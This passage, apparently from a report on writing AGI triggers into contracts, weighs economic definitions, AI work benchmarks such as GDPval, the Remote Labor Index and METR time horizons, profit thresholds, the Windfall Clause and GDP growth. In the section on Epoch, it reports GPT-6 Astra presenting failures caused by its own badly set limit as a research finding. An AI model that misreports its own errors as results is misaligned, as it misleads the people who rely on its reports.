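AI Snake Oil gives a reason to expect real weights to move this way. As automation lowers the cost of a task, the task loses economic value, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If half the workers in the first two kinds of work moved into construction and transport, AI's coverage, weighted by number of workers, would fall from 46 to 35 percent. If a definition uses current weights, the threshold might therefore keep moving away as AI improves. In *Sam Altman now says AGI or human level AI is not a super useful term* (2025), a CNBC report reposted by Newsio, Altman also mentions the changing nature of work as a problem for any definition based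 on how much of the world's work AI can do.

Coverage could also rise without any improvement in the system. If AI made programmers and office staff so productive that their pay doubled, coverage measured at current wages would rise to 62 percent. Weighting by current wages therefore makes the trigger depend on the labor market as well as the technology. A system could pass one year and fail the next, so the contract would have to specify whether the rights that ended when it passed come back.

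Fixed weights avoid this, and some forecasters already use them. Aguilera Briones describes a common threshold in forecasting and risk research, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025. By 2035, though, a fixed list would include jobs that hardly anyone does and omit jobs that nobody had thought of in 2025. That may be acceptable in a ten-year contract, since both sides can at least look up the list.

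Statistical agencies often compromise by updating the basket regularly and linking each year's change to the last. A drafter could copy this by adding up only the changes in AI's performance, weighted by each year's wages. The pay cut in the example would then leave coverage at 53 percent, because the system's performance hasn't changed. But the running total can exceed 100 percent. If AI masters work earning 60 percent of wages, that work's share then shrinks to 20 percent, and AI goes on to master the other 80 percent, the changes add up to 140 percent.

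Naming any of these methods would be better than naming none, because each side could otherwise pick its weights after seeing the results. More ordinary statistical choices have led to disputes over money, as when investors sued Argentina after it changed the base year of its growth figures.

### Feasibility or adoption

"Outperforms" could mean that the system *can* do the work better than people, or that it already does so in workplaces across the economy. Economists call the first feasibility and the second adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; companies then build it into widely used products; and productivity and employment measurably change only after that.

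The stages can be far apart. US factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. But a legal or regulatory obstacle could keep a capable system off the market for years, and under the 2019 contract each of those years might have been worth billions of dollars to Microsoft.

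AI Snake Oil argues that the concept of feasibility doesn't apply here, because outperforming humans at most valuable work is a fact about the world, not about an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a category error. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. The essay predicts that society won't, so AI could not do the researcher's job however capable it became. It also argues that nobody can build a realistic enough imitation of a workplace to find out in advance what AI could do there.

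This is persuasive about whole jobs but less so about tasks. Researchers already give AI and professionals the same assignments and compare the results, and two companies could use such a comparison as their trigger. But they can't assume that a judge will read "outperforms" that way. The survey told its respondents, "*Think feasibility, not adoption*", an instruction that OpenAI's definition doesn't include. Even with that instruction, the researchers who ran the survey suspect that some respondents answered the question about occupations as if it required adoption.

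### How the definition scores

These gaps largely explain why the charter definition got only "partial", the middle of three grades, on every criterion in Aguilera Briones's framework, which is called DAF-AGI. Aguilera Briones gives a reason for each grade:

- **A workable test.** Someone could measure the result in principle, but the job would be enormous and contested, and feasibility is hard to settle without deployment.
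- **Breadth.** The definition is meant to cover many fields, but whoever applies it chooses the occupations.
- **Autonomy.** It requires autonomy without giving a condition that anyone could verify.
- **Comparison group.** It compares AI with human workers but sets no percentile, quality or cost.
- **Stability over time.** The labor market changes slowly, but no rule governs how to update the list of occupations.

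Looser definitions, which only require AI to match people on most cognitive tasks, do worse, rating "low" on four of the five. Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI. The result under the economic definition was indeterminate because there was no evidence that AI had replaced labor on a broad scale.

A separate audit examines who controls each definition. OpenAI wrote this one and can revise it internally without disclosing how. The company has financial reasons to claim AGI early when it is raising money, and other reasons to deny it when AGI would bring regulation or end contractual rights. The charter does not name anyone to certify whether the definition has been met or give outsiders a way to appeal.

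The reasons behind the scores are more useful than the scores themselves. Aguilera Briones, who also chose the definitions and wrote the criteria, concedes that the exercise shows the method to be plausible, not valid. Independent raters could apply the published scoring rules and might reach different results. The scale is also coarse, since a definition missing one detail and a definition missing five can both get "partial". The scores apply only to the charter's single sentence, and a contract that added a list of occupations, a percentile and a base year would probably score much higher.

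### Measuring work or measuring ability

The main defense of defining AGI by work, despite these gaps, is that people care about work. AGI matters to most of them because of what it might do to jobs, incomes and companies, and an economic definition measures that directly. Togelius doubts the concept of AGI but defends the economic version as the one relevant to "actual human concerns". AI Snake Oil rejects AGI as a milestone but agrees that AI which outperformed everyone at most valuable work would unquestionably have a large impact.

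One objection to defining AGI by economic value is that this value isn't a property of the AI system itself. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap and can work around the clock, without coming close to human understanding. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI on human cognitive abilities, points out that a generally intelligent system could be economically useless if it were too slow or too expensive to run, while a narrow system for discovering drugs could be extremely valuable.

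The two approaches also set very different bars. Hendrycks and colleagues say their cognitive definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They compare a system with one well-educated person, and no such person can do most of the jobs in an economy. To meet OpenAI's definition, a system would need the specialized skills of nurses, lawyers, electricians and hundreds of other occupations. The cognitive bar is lower in that respect, so AI could reach it years earlier.

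OpenAI has defined AGI both with and without reference to work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Toner lists both versions and argues that the differences between definitions would hardly matter if AI improved evenly, because it would then meet them all at about the same time. But AI is far better at some things than others, so the dates could be far apart. If a contract refers only to "AGI", the two parties who sign it may expect its AGI terms to take effect in different decades.

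Which approach is better depends on what the trigger is for. Microsoft and OpenAI were dividing up commercial rights, so a measure of commercial value suited the purpose, whatever its faults. An economic measure would also suit a law that pays benefits to displaced workers. It would be a poor trigger for a duty to take safety precautions, because AI could help someone build a weapon long before it outperformed people at most jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that safety measures follow capabilities and that labor and education policy follow observed economic change. A single AGI trigger for both would probably come too late for safety measures or too early for labor and education policy.

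## Testing AI against human work, task by task

A contract could replace "most economically valuable work" with a score on a published test. The parties would agree on the test and the pass mark, and a judge would only have to look up the result. But the outcome would depend heavily on which test they chose. On one test, an OpenAI model matched or beat professionals about 71 percent of the time in December 2025. On another, the best model had reached only 41.3 percent by November 2026. A clause with a 50 percent threshold would have taken effect under the first test but not the second.

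### From occupations to tasks

Researchers often begin with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency. Its advantage for a drafter is that neither party wrote it. But the database only describes the work, so someone still has to find out whether AI can do it.

Researchers first used written descriptions of work tasks to estimate which ones AI could help with. In 2023, Eloundou and others had people and a language model judge which O*NET tasks a language model could speed up. These "exposure" scores are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers can give an AI an accountant's work and look at the results. Those results are more useful than old predictions to a court deciding whether AI outperforms accountants.

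### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built using O*NET. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60 percent of tasks were digital, weighted by the O*NET ratings. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

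Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. The average task takes a professional seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and had other professionals in the same field compare unlabeled human and AI versions. The comparison was not fully blind because some models' work has recognizable traits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

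The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025).

OpenAI could have cited that result as proof that it had met the 2019 definition of AGI, but Microsoft would have had good grounds to object. The score counts ties as successes, and tying with people isn't outperforming them. It also measures how often the AI wins, not how much of the work it does better. A score of 50 percent could mean that the AI wins every comparison in half the occupations and loses every one in the rest, or that it wins half the time in all 44. Five tasks per occupation are enough to distinguish these extremes, but not to count the occupations in which AI is better. A system with an even chance of beating an accountant on each task would win at least three of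 the five tasks half the time.

GDPval also excludes manual labor and tasks that require extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task comes with all the context the worker needs, and model performance fell when OpenAI withheld some of it.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their test skips industries like government and real estate to concentrate on fields such as chip design and finance. That is reasonable for tracking the best models, but it would be wrong for a trigger about *most* work, which has to include the fields where AI matters least.

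Newer models are harder to compare with people. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses an adapted version of GDPval and reports the results as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra did better on most of the other tests. Elo ratings rank models against each other, but a contract would need the share of tasks on which a model matches people. Someone would have to pay experts to measure that share again for each new model. OpenAI collected three outputs per task and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour.

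### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the job site Upwork and bought samples of their past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After filtering the samples and adding some work from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects with a total price of $143,991. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different center stone. Another asks for a floor plan and renderings from a scanned plan and photographs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

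Graders compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Courts are used to standards like this, so this test would fit into a contract more easily than GDPval's question of which document is better. But the AI again gets credit for equaling the professional, so the published score does not show how often it does better.

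In October 2025, the best AI agent (a system that carries out work on its own) passed 2.5 percent of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That was more than double the 17.9 percent scored by its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1.

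Some of the rise since October 2025 probably came from giving the models more help. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it, so an AI could pass while saving the client very little. Anthropic's page gives the Fable 5.2 result at "high effort" and does not name the graders. A contract would have to specify the budget, the tools and the graders as well as the pass mark.

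The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, jobs that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably raise AI's score. The index also leaves out back-end programming, which graders can't easily check in a web browser. That exclusion may lower the score, because programming is one of AI's strengths.

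A test can also be interrupted. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, US export controls cut off the first run of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. Its score at that point was 16.1 percent, but it would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects. If a contract had set the threshold at 15 percent, the parties could have gone to court over whether the model had met it.

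Because of its safety features, Fable 5 refused some requests or passed them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to decide whether to count the older model's answers or score a failure. This affected roughly 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. A contract that refers to "a system" should specify whether that means the model alone or the product with its safeguards and fallbacks.

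### What a score of 41.3 percent proves

A score on 240 projects is an estimate of how the AI would do on all projects of the same kind. With *p* for the score and *n* for the number of projects, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 0.062

Fable 5.2's true rate is therefore probably between 35 and 48 percent. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance. But Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 percent, differ by only one project.

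Even the number of projects behind the scores is uncertain. Scale Labs states on its official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, that scores use only the 230 private projects and exclude ten public ones. But the listed scores of 8.33 and 6.25 percent correspond to 20 and 15 projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives either figure. The difference hardly changes the margin of error, which Scale Labs doesn't publish for this score, but the ten projects could decide who wins a close case.

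Suppose a contract requires 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 50 percent. The pass mark is then:

0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240) ≈ 0.553

The multiplier is smaller because only a mistake in one direction matters. The system would have to pass 133 projects, or 134 if the exact binomial distribution replaces this approximation. This threshold protects the party that loses rights when the trigger occurs, but it disadvantages the other party, because a system with a true rate of 55 percent would fail about half the time.

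If the contract requires only a score above 50 percent, a system with a true rate of 45 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, and a better chance if its developer could repeat the test. A judge might not add a safety margin that the contract lacks, and a score of 51 percent might be enough under the ordinary civil standard of proof.

Halving the margin of error would take four times as many projects, or about 960. But the formula also assumes that the projects were drawn at random from the work the contract covers, and the researchers instead used what freelancers were willing to sell from a limited set of categories. Adding more projects from those categories would not show how AI does in nursing or construction.

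### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reports the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Software engineers and other specialists attempt each task against the clock. The AI then tries the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

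log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, equals 2^(α/β).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR released an updated measurement in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

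A trigger could be set at a horizon of, say, one month of human work, but a model's exact horizon is uncertain, partly because the human times used to calculate it are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined the 228 tasks METR used before the update and found that 29 percent relied on an expert's figure instead of a valid measured time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to GPT-6 Astra, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate of progress, an error that large would move the date of the trigger by about four months either way.

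A time horizon also doesn't measure what share of work AI can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't yet know the company, so an experienced employee might be much faster. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

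The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index, but it didn't work because AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. AI couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but it finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So a court could not infer from a one-month horizon, even an accurate one, whether AI outperforms humans at most work.

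### Usage records

Unlike these tests of whether AI can do the work, usage indices measure whether people ask it to. The best known is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) and sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task. It doesn't grade Claude's answers or compare them with human work.

The results also depend on whose conversations the researchers study. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) sorts chats from WildChat, a public collection, in a similar way. It finds relatively less educational use than Anthropic's index and more use in protective services, the category that includes police and firefighters.

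Such data could be summarized by counting the occupations in which a minimum share of tasks appears in a minimum number of conversations. The parties would have to choose both minimums, and the count could vary widely depending on their choice. It could also include conversations whose output was never used on the job, such as a student's question about a nursing task or a contract draft that a lawyer threw away. A company's usage records would be useful evidence in a dispute about adoption, but the other side would need access to them.

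The table compares the four instruments under a clause that takes effect when AI matches or beats people on more than half of the work.

| Instrument | What it covers | Comparison with people | Recent result | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 graded computer-based tasks in 44 occupations | Experts compare unlabeled human and AI work | 70.9% (December 2025) | Yes |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's version | 41.3% (November 2026) | No |
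| METR time horizons | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | Time a skilled person needs | About one work week (November 2026) | Gives a task length, not a share |
| Usage indices | AI conversations sorted by O*NET task | None | No single score | Measures use, not performance |

### When graders disagree

Human grading makes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index realistic, but it adds another source of error. Two experts agreed on only 71 percent of GDPval comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues reported more than 94 percent agreement between graders on the Remote Labor Index, but they measured it when AI failed almost every project. Two graders who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. If they each accepted 41 percent at random, they would agree only about half the time. The 94 percent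 figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliable graders would be near a 50 percent threshold.

Automatic grading would be cheaper and more consistent, but it has the worse problem of overrating newer models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models roughly matched those of human graders. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, while human graders gave them 6.25 and 8.33 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the client also needed was malformed, which a grader could notice only by opening the 3D file in the right software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company track its progress, but it could have triggered a contract with a 15 percent threshold much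 too early.

### Tests that expire before the contract

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology under the 2019 contract was due to last through 2030. Most AI tests stop being useful much sooner. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and leading models have since levelled off between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no system can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting results. A contract with a pass mark of 95 percent might have looked sensible when the parties signed it, but no system could have met it.

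METR's tests have become outdated even faster. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. In February, it reported that the new set was already "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. By May, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

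Updating a test keeps it useful to researchers but can change what a contract requires. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models on its own staff's work, dropped a basic charting task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. But if a contract required AI to pass most of Epoch's tasks, removing each one that AI learned to do could prevent the trigger from ever being met.

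### Passing a test and doing a job

Epoch's results also show that a model can meet most of the criteria for a task without producing work that is ready to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models with the same criteria they would use for an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in a later round, the newer models did not meet the standard for employees either.

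METR found a similar weakness in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A company can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically. Choosing a research direction is harder to check because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

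Jobs also link tasks. If a job has five steps and AI gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will get all five right only about a third of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In practice, a person often corrects them, so the AI may save a lot of labor without meeting the requirement in OpenAI's definition that AGI be "highly autonomous".

### Have the scores shown up in the economy?

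There is some evidence that AI has changed paid work, but much less than a score of 70.9 percent might suggest. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's price also became a better predictor of who got hired, while ratings, education and experience became less predictive.

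AI also creates freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than for comparable postings, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. These are associations, and neither Upwork study covers the period after Fable 5.2. The UCLA data end when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was around 4 percent, so they can't show what happens to freelancers when AI can do 41 percent of the projects.

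One explanation for the gap is that companies adopt technology slowly, as factories did with electricity. Anthropic has every reason to adopt its own products quickly, so its experience hints at what might follow elsewhere. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But people still have to check the results, and reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their week.

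The other explanation is that the tests overstate what AI can do. Hong and colleagues note that researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's experience is strong evidence for this view. Epoch was willing to automate its work, and it automated making charts once AI got good enough at it, so slow adoption can't explain why it rejected the rest.

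Both explanations, slow adoption and poor measurement, are probably right for different kinds of work. Anthropic's experience suggests that other companies could already get much more from AI in areas like coding, where results are easy to check. Poor measurement seems the better explanation for work that depends on judgment, such as Epoch's. If AI scored high on GDPval but no one had lost a job, OpenAI could blame slow adoption in court, while Microsoft could argue that the score was misleading.

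## Profit, growth and employment as triggers

A contract can avoid arguments about test scores by relying on a published figure, such as a company's profit or a country's economic growth. Accountants and statisticians produce these figures regularly, and judges are used to reading them. But a company calculates its own profit, which gives it some control over the trigger. An independent agency usually calculates economic growth, but many things besides AI affect it.

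### Profit earned and the ability to earn it

Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion test reportedly concerned the ability to generate profit, not profit already earned. Fletcher and Khan find the word "generate" unclear. It could mean that the AI itself must create new economic value, in which case someone would have to prove where the money came from. It could also mean that the parties add up the income and costs of a product. Fletcher and Khan think the threshold would be little more than a waiting period under this second reading, perhaps ten years judging by the revenue of Microsoft's Copilot.

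Earned profit is easier to prove because auditors check it. But accounting rules leave room for judgment, and profit also depends on decisions unrelated to how capable the AI is. Suppose a company sells $220 billion of AI services in a year, spends $70 billion running them, and owns chips it bought for $240 billion. It has to spread the cost of the chips over the years it expects to use them. If it expects six years, it deducts $40 billion a year and reports a profit of $110 billion. The table shows how that profit changes if one thing is different.

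| Change | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| None | $110 billion |
| The company spreads the cost of its chips over three years instead of six | $70 billion |
| It spends another $60 billion on training its next model | $50 billion |
| A rival forces it to cut prices by a quarter, and it sells the same amount | $55 billion |

The company's current models are equally capable in all four cases, but its annual profit passes the $100 billion threshold only in the first. A threshold for total profit over many years would make the chip schedule matter less, because the company eventually deducts the full $240 billion either way. This change wouldn't solve the problems of reinvestment and prices.

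Competition could make profit especially misleading as a sign of AGI. If several companies developed AGI at about the same time, they might undercut each other until none of them earned much, and their customers would get most of the benefit. Nadella predicted something similar in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Satya Nadella*), saying that the big winners from AI would be the industries that use it, not technology companies. On the other hand, a company with no serious competitors could pass the threshold with a mediocre model, and a large oil company can earn $100 billion in a good year without any AI.

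A company that could make $100 billion in profit but spends the money on research would still pass a test of the *ability* to earn profit. But the parties would have to agree on what to assume about prices, competitors and the supply of chips. Courts estimate hypothetical profits when they award damages for lost business, but they prefer to work from a track record, which a system that hasn't been sold doesn't have.

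### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a profit trigger that needs no definition of AGI. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profit so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain it. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. As with income tax, the rate would rise in bands:

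| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The first band ends at $268 billion and the second at $2.68 trillion, so the company owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
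- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

This design has two advantages over a fixed threshold. Inflation and ordinary growth make $100 billion easier to earn every year, but a share of world output stays equally hard to earn. The bands also make accounting disputes less important. If all of Microsoft's rights ended at $100 billion, an adjustment of $1 billion could decide whether Microsoft kept them. Under the Windfall Clause, the same adjustment would change the payment by $10 million in the second band and $200 million in the third.

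If world output is roughly $100 trillion, the figure Patel uses, payments would begin at a profit of $100 billion. A company could reach that profit without transformative AI, but it would owe little if it did. On a profit of $200 billion, it would owe only $1 billion.

The clause still depends on profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would avoid it through contractual loopholes or "strategic accounting practices". They think careful drafting and monitoring would solve only part of the problem. In the top band, every extra dollar a company spends on research reduces its payment by 50 cents. A company that spent all its income on research would owe nothing, however powerful its AI became.

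The clause is also easiest to sign when a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company directors could lawfully agree to it because the expected cost was low and courts judge a decision by what directors knew at the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a mathematical model of the proposal, likewise assumes that companies give up little of their expected revenue by joining. Microsoft accepted the original AGI clause for much the same reason. Directors who now expect enormous profits from AI would find it harder to justify signing a windfall clause.

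### Ten percent growth

Nadella's benchmark of 10 percent growth measures the whole economy, so no company can meet it by changing its accounts. But he gave several versions in the interview with Patel, mentioning 10 percent, 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries, before settling on "the world growing at 10%". An economy doubles in about seven years at 10 percent annual growth and in about fourteen at 5 percent. Nadella also suggested that developed countries' 2 percent growth is about zero after inflation, although the rates governments usually announce already exclude inflation.

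This is fine in an interview, where Nadella was explaining what would impress him, but a contract would have to specify the region, the data source and the treatment of inflation. It would also have to specify how long the growth must last, because growth can be briefly high when an economy rebounds from a recession. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns.

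A growth trigger would probably also come late. Nadella told Patel that deploying AI would be "a real challenge" because companies have to change how they work. A late trigger would have suited Microsoft, which at the time stood to lose rights once AGI arrived, but it could have meant that OpenAI had to share its technology for years after building AGI.

### Late figures that keep changing

Even the best national statistics arrive late and are later revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. On October 29, 2026, its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* reported that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent from July through September. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* raised the figure to 4.3 percent. An annual rate is the growth that would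 result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose 1.1 percent during the quarter itself, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

Such revisions are common. BEA raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 percent in its second estimate to 2.2 percent in its third. In December 2025, *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* (Fox Business) reported that the economy had shrunk at a rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of that year. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that by November 2026 the official figure for that quarter was growth of 0.1 percent.

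| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The economist Menzie Chinn also follows "core GDP", which combines consumer spending and private fixed investment. BEA revised growth in this measure for the third quarter of 2026 from 4.9 to 5.8 percent, so a trigger set at 5 percent would have been met in November but not in October. It might not have stayed met for long, since *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) gives a forecast of only 2.9 percent for the next quarter.

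The revision is awkward for an AI trigger because software accounted for much of the increase in investment, and IANS reports that this mainly reflected new price data. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If they decide that software prices rose less than they thought, measured output goes up, even if nobody has written more software. AI may make real output harder to measure by quickly changing both the price and the quality of software.

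Publication can also be delayed. After the US government shutdown in 2025, BEA replaced two estimates due on October 30 and November 26 with a single one in December, according to *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)*. It put GDP growth at 4.3 percent. But gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same economy by adding up what people and companies earn, grew by only 2.4 percent, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The two totals are equal in theory, but whether a 3 percent growth trigger was met would have depended on which one the contract named.

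### How much of the growth is due to AI?

If a contract required growth *caused by AI*, the parties would need to know how fast the economy would have grown without it. No agency publishes that number, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) shows why it would be hard to estimate. According to the October figures, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and software investment at 9.6 percent. But consumer spending, a much larger part of the economy, also grew, at 3.8 percent. Home building fell, partly because data centers competed with it for resources.

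Much of this AI boom was also spending on data centers and equipment, whereas Nadella was thinking of growth from using AI. That spending counts toward GDP even if the finished data centers never do any useful work. When an American company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged. A Chinese news report, 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, puts the total drag from trade at 3.21 percentage points for the quarter. Looking only at investment therefore greatly overstates AI's contribution to growth. Core GDP has the same flaw, because it includes the chips but doesn't subtract the imports.

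The parties could leave out causation and base the trigger on growth alone. That would be much easier to enforce, but an oil boom or a recovery from recession could then set it off. Insurers call this basis risk, the risk that the trigger is met without the event it stands for, or that the event happens without the trigger being met.

### Productivity, pay and unemployment

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, seems closer to what AGI would change, since it doesn't rise merely because more people have jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index had risen sharply over roughly the same period, but productivity growth showed nothing unusual that a trigger could have detected. Revisions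 would also affect a productivity trigger, because productivity calculations use much of the same output data as GDP.

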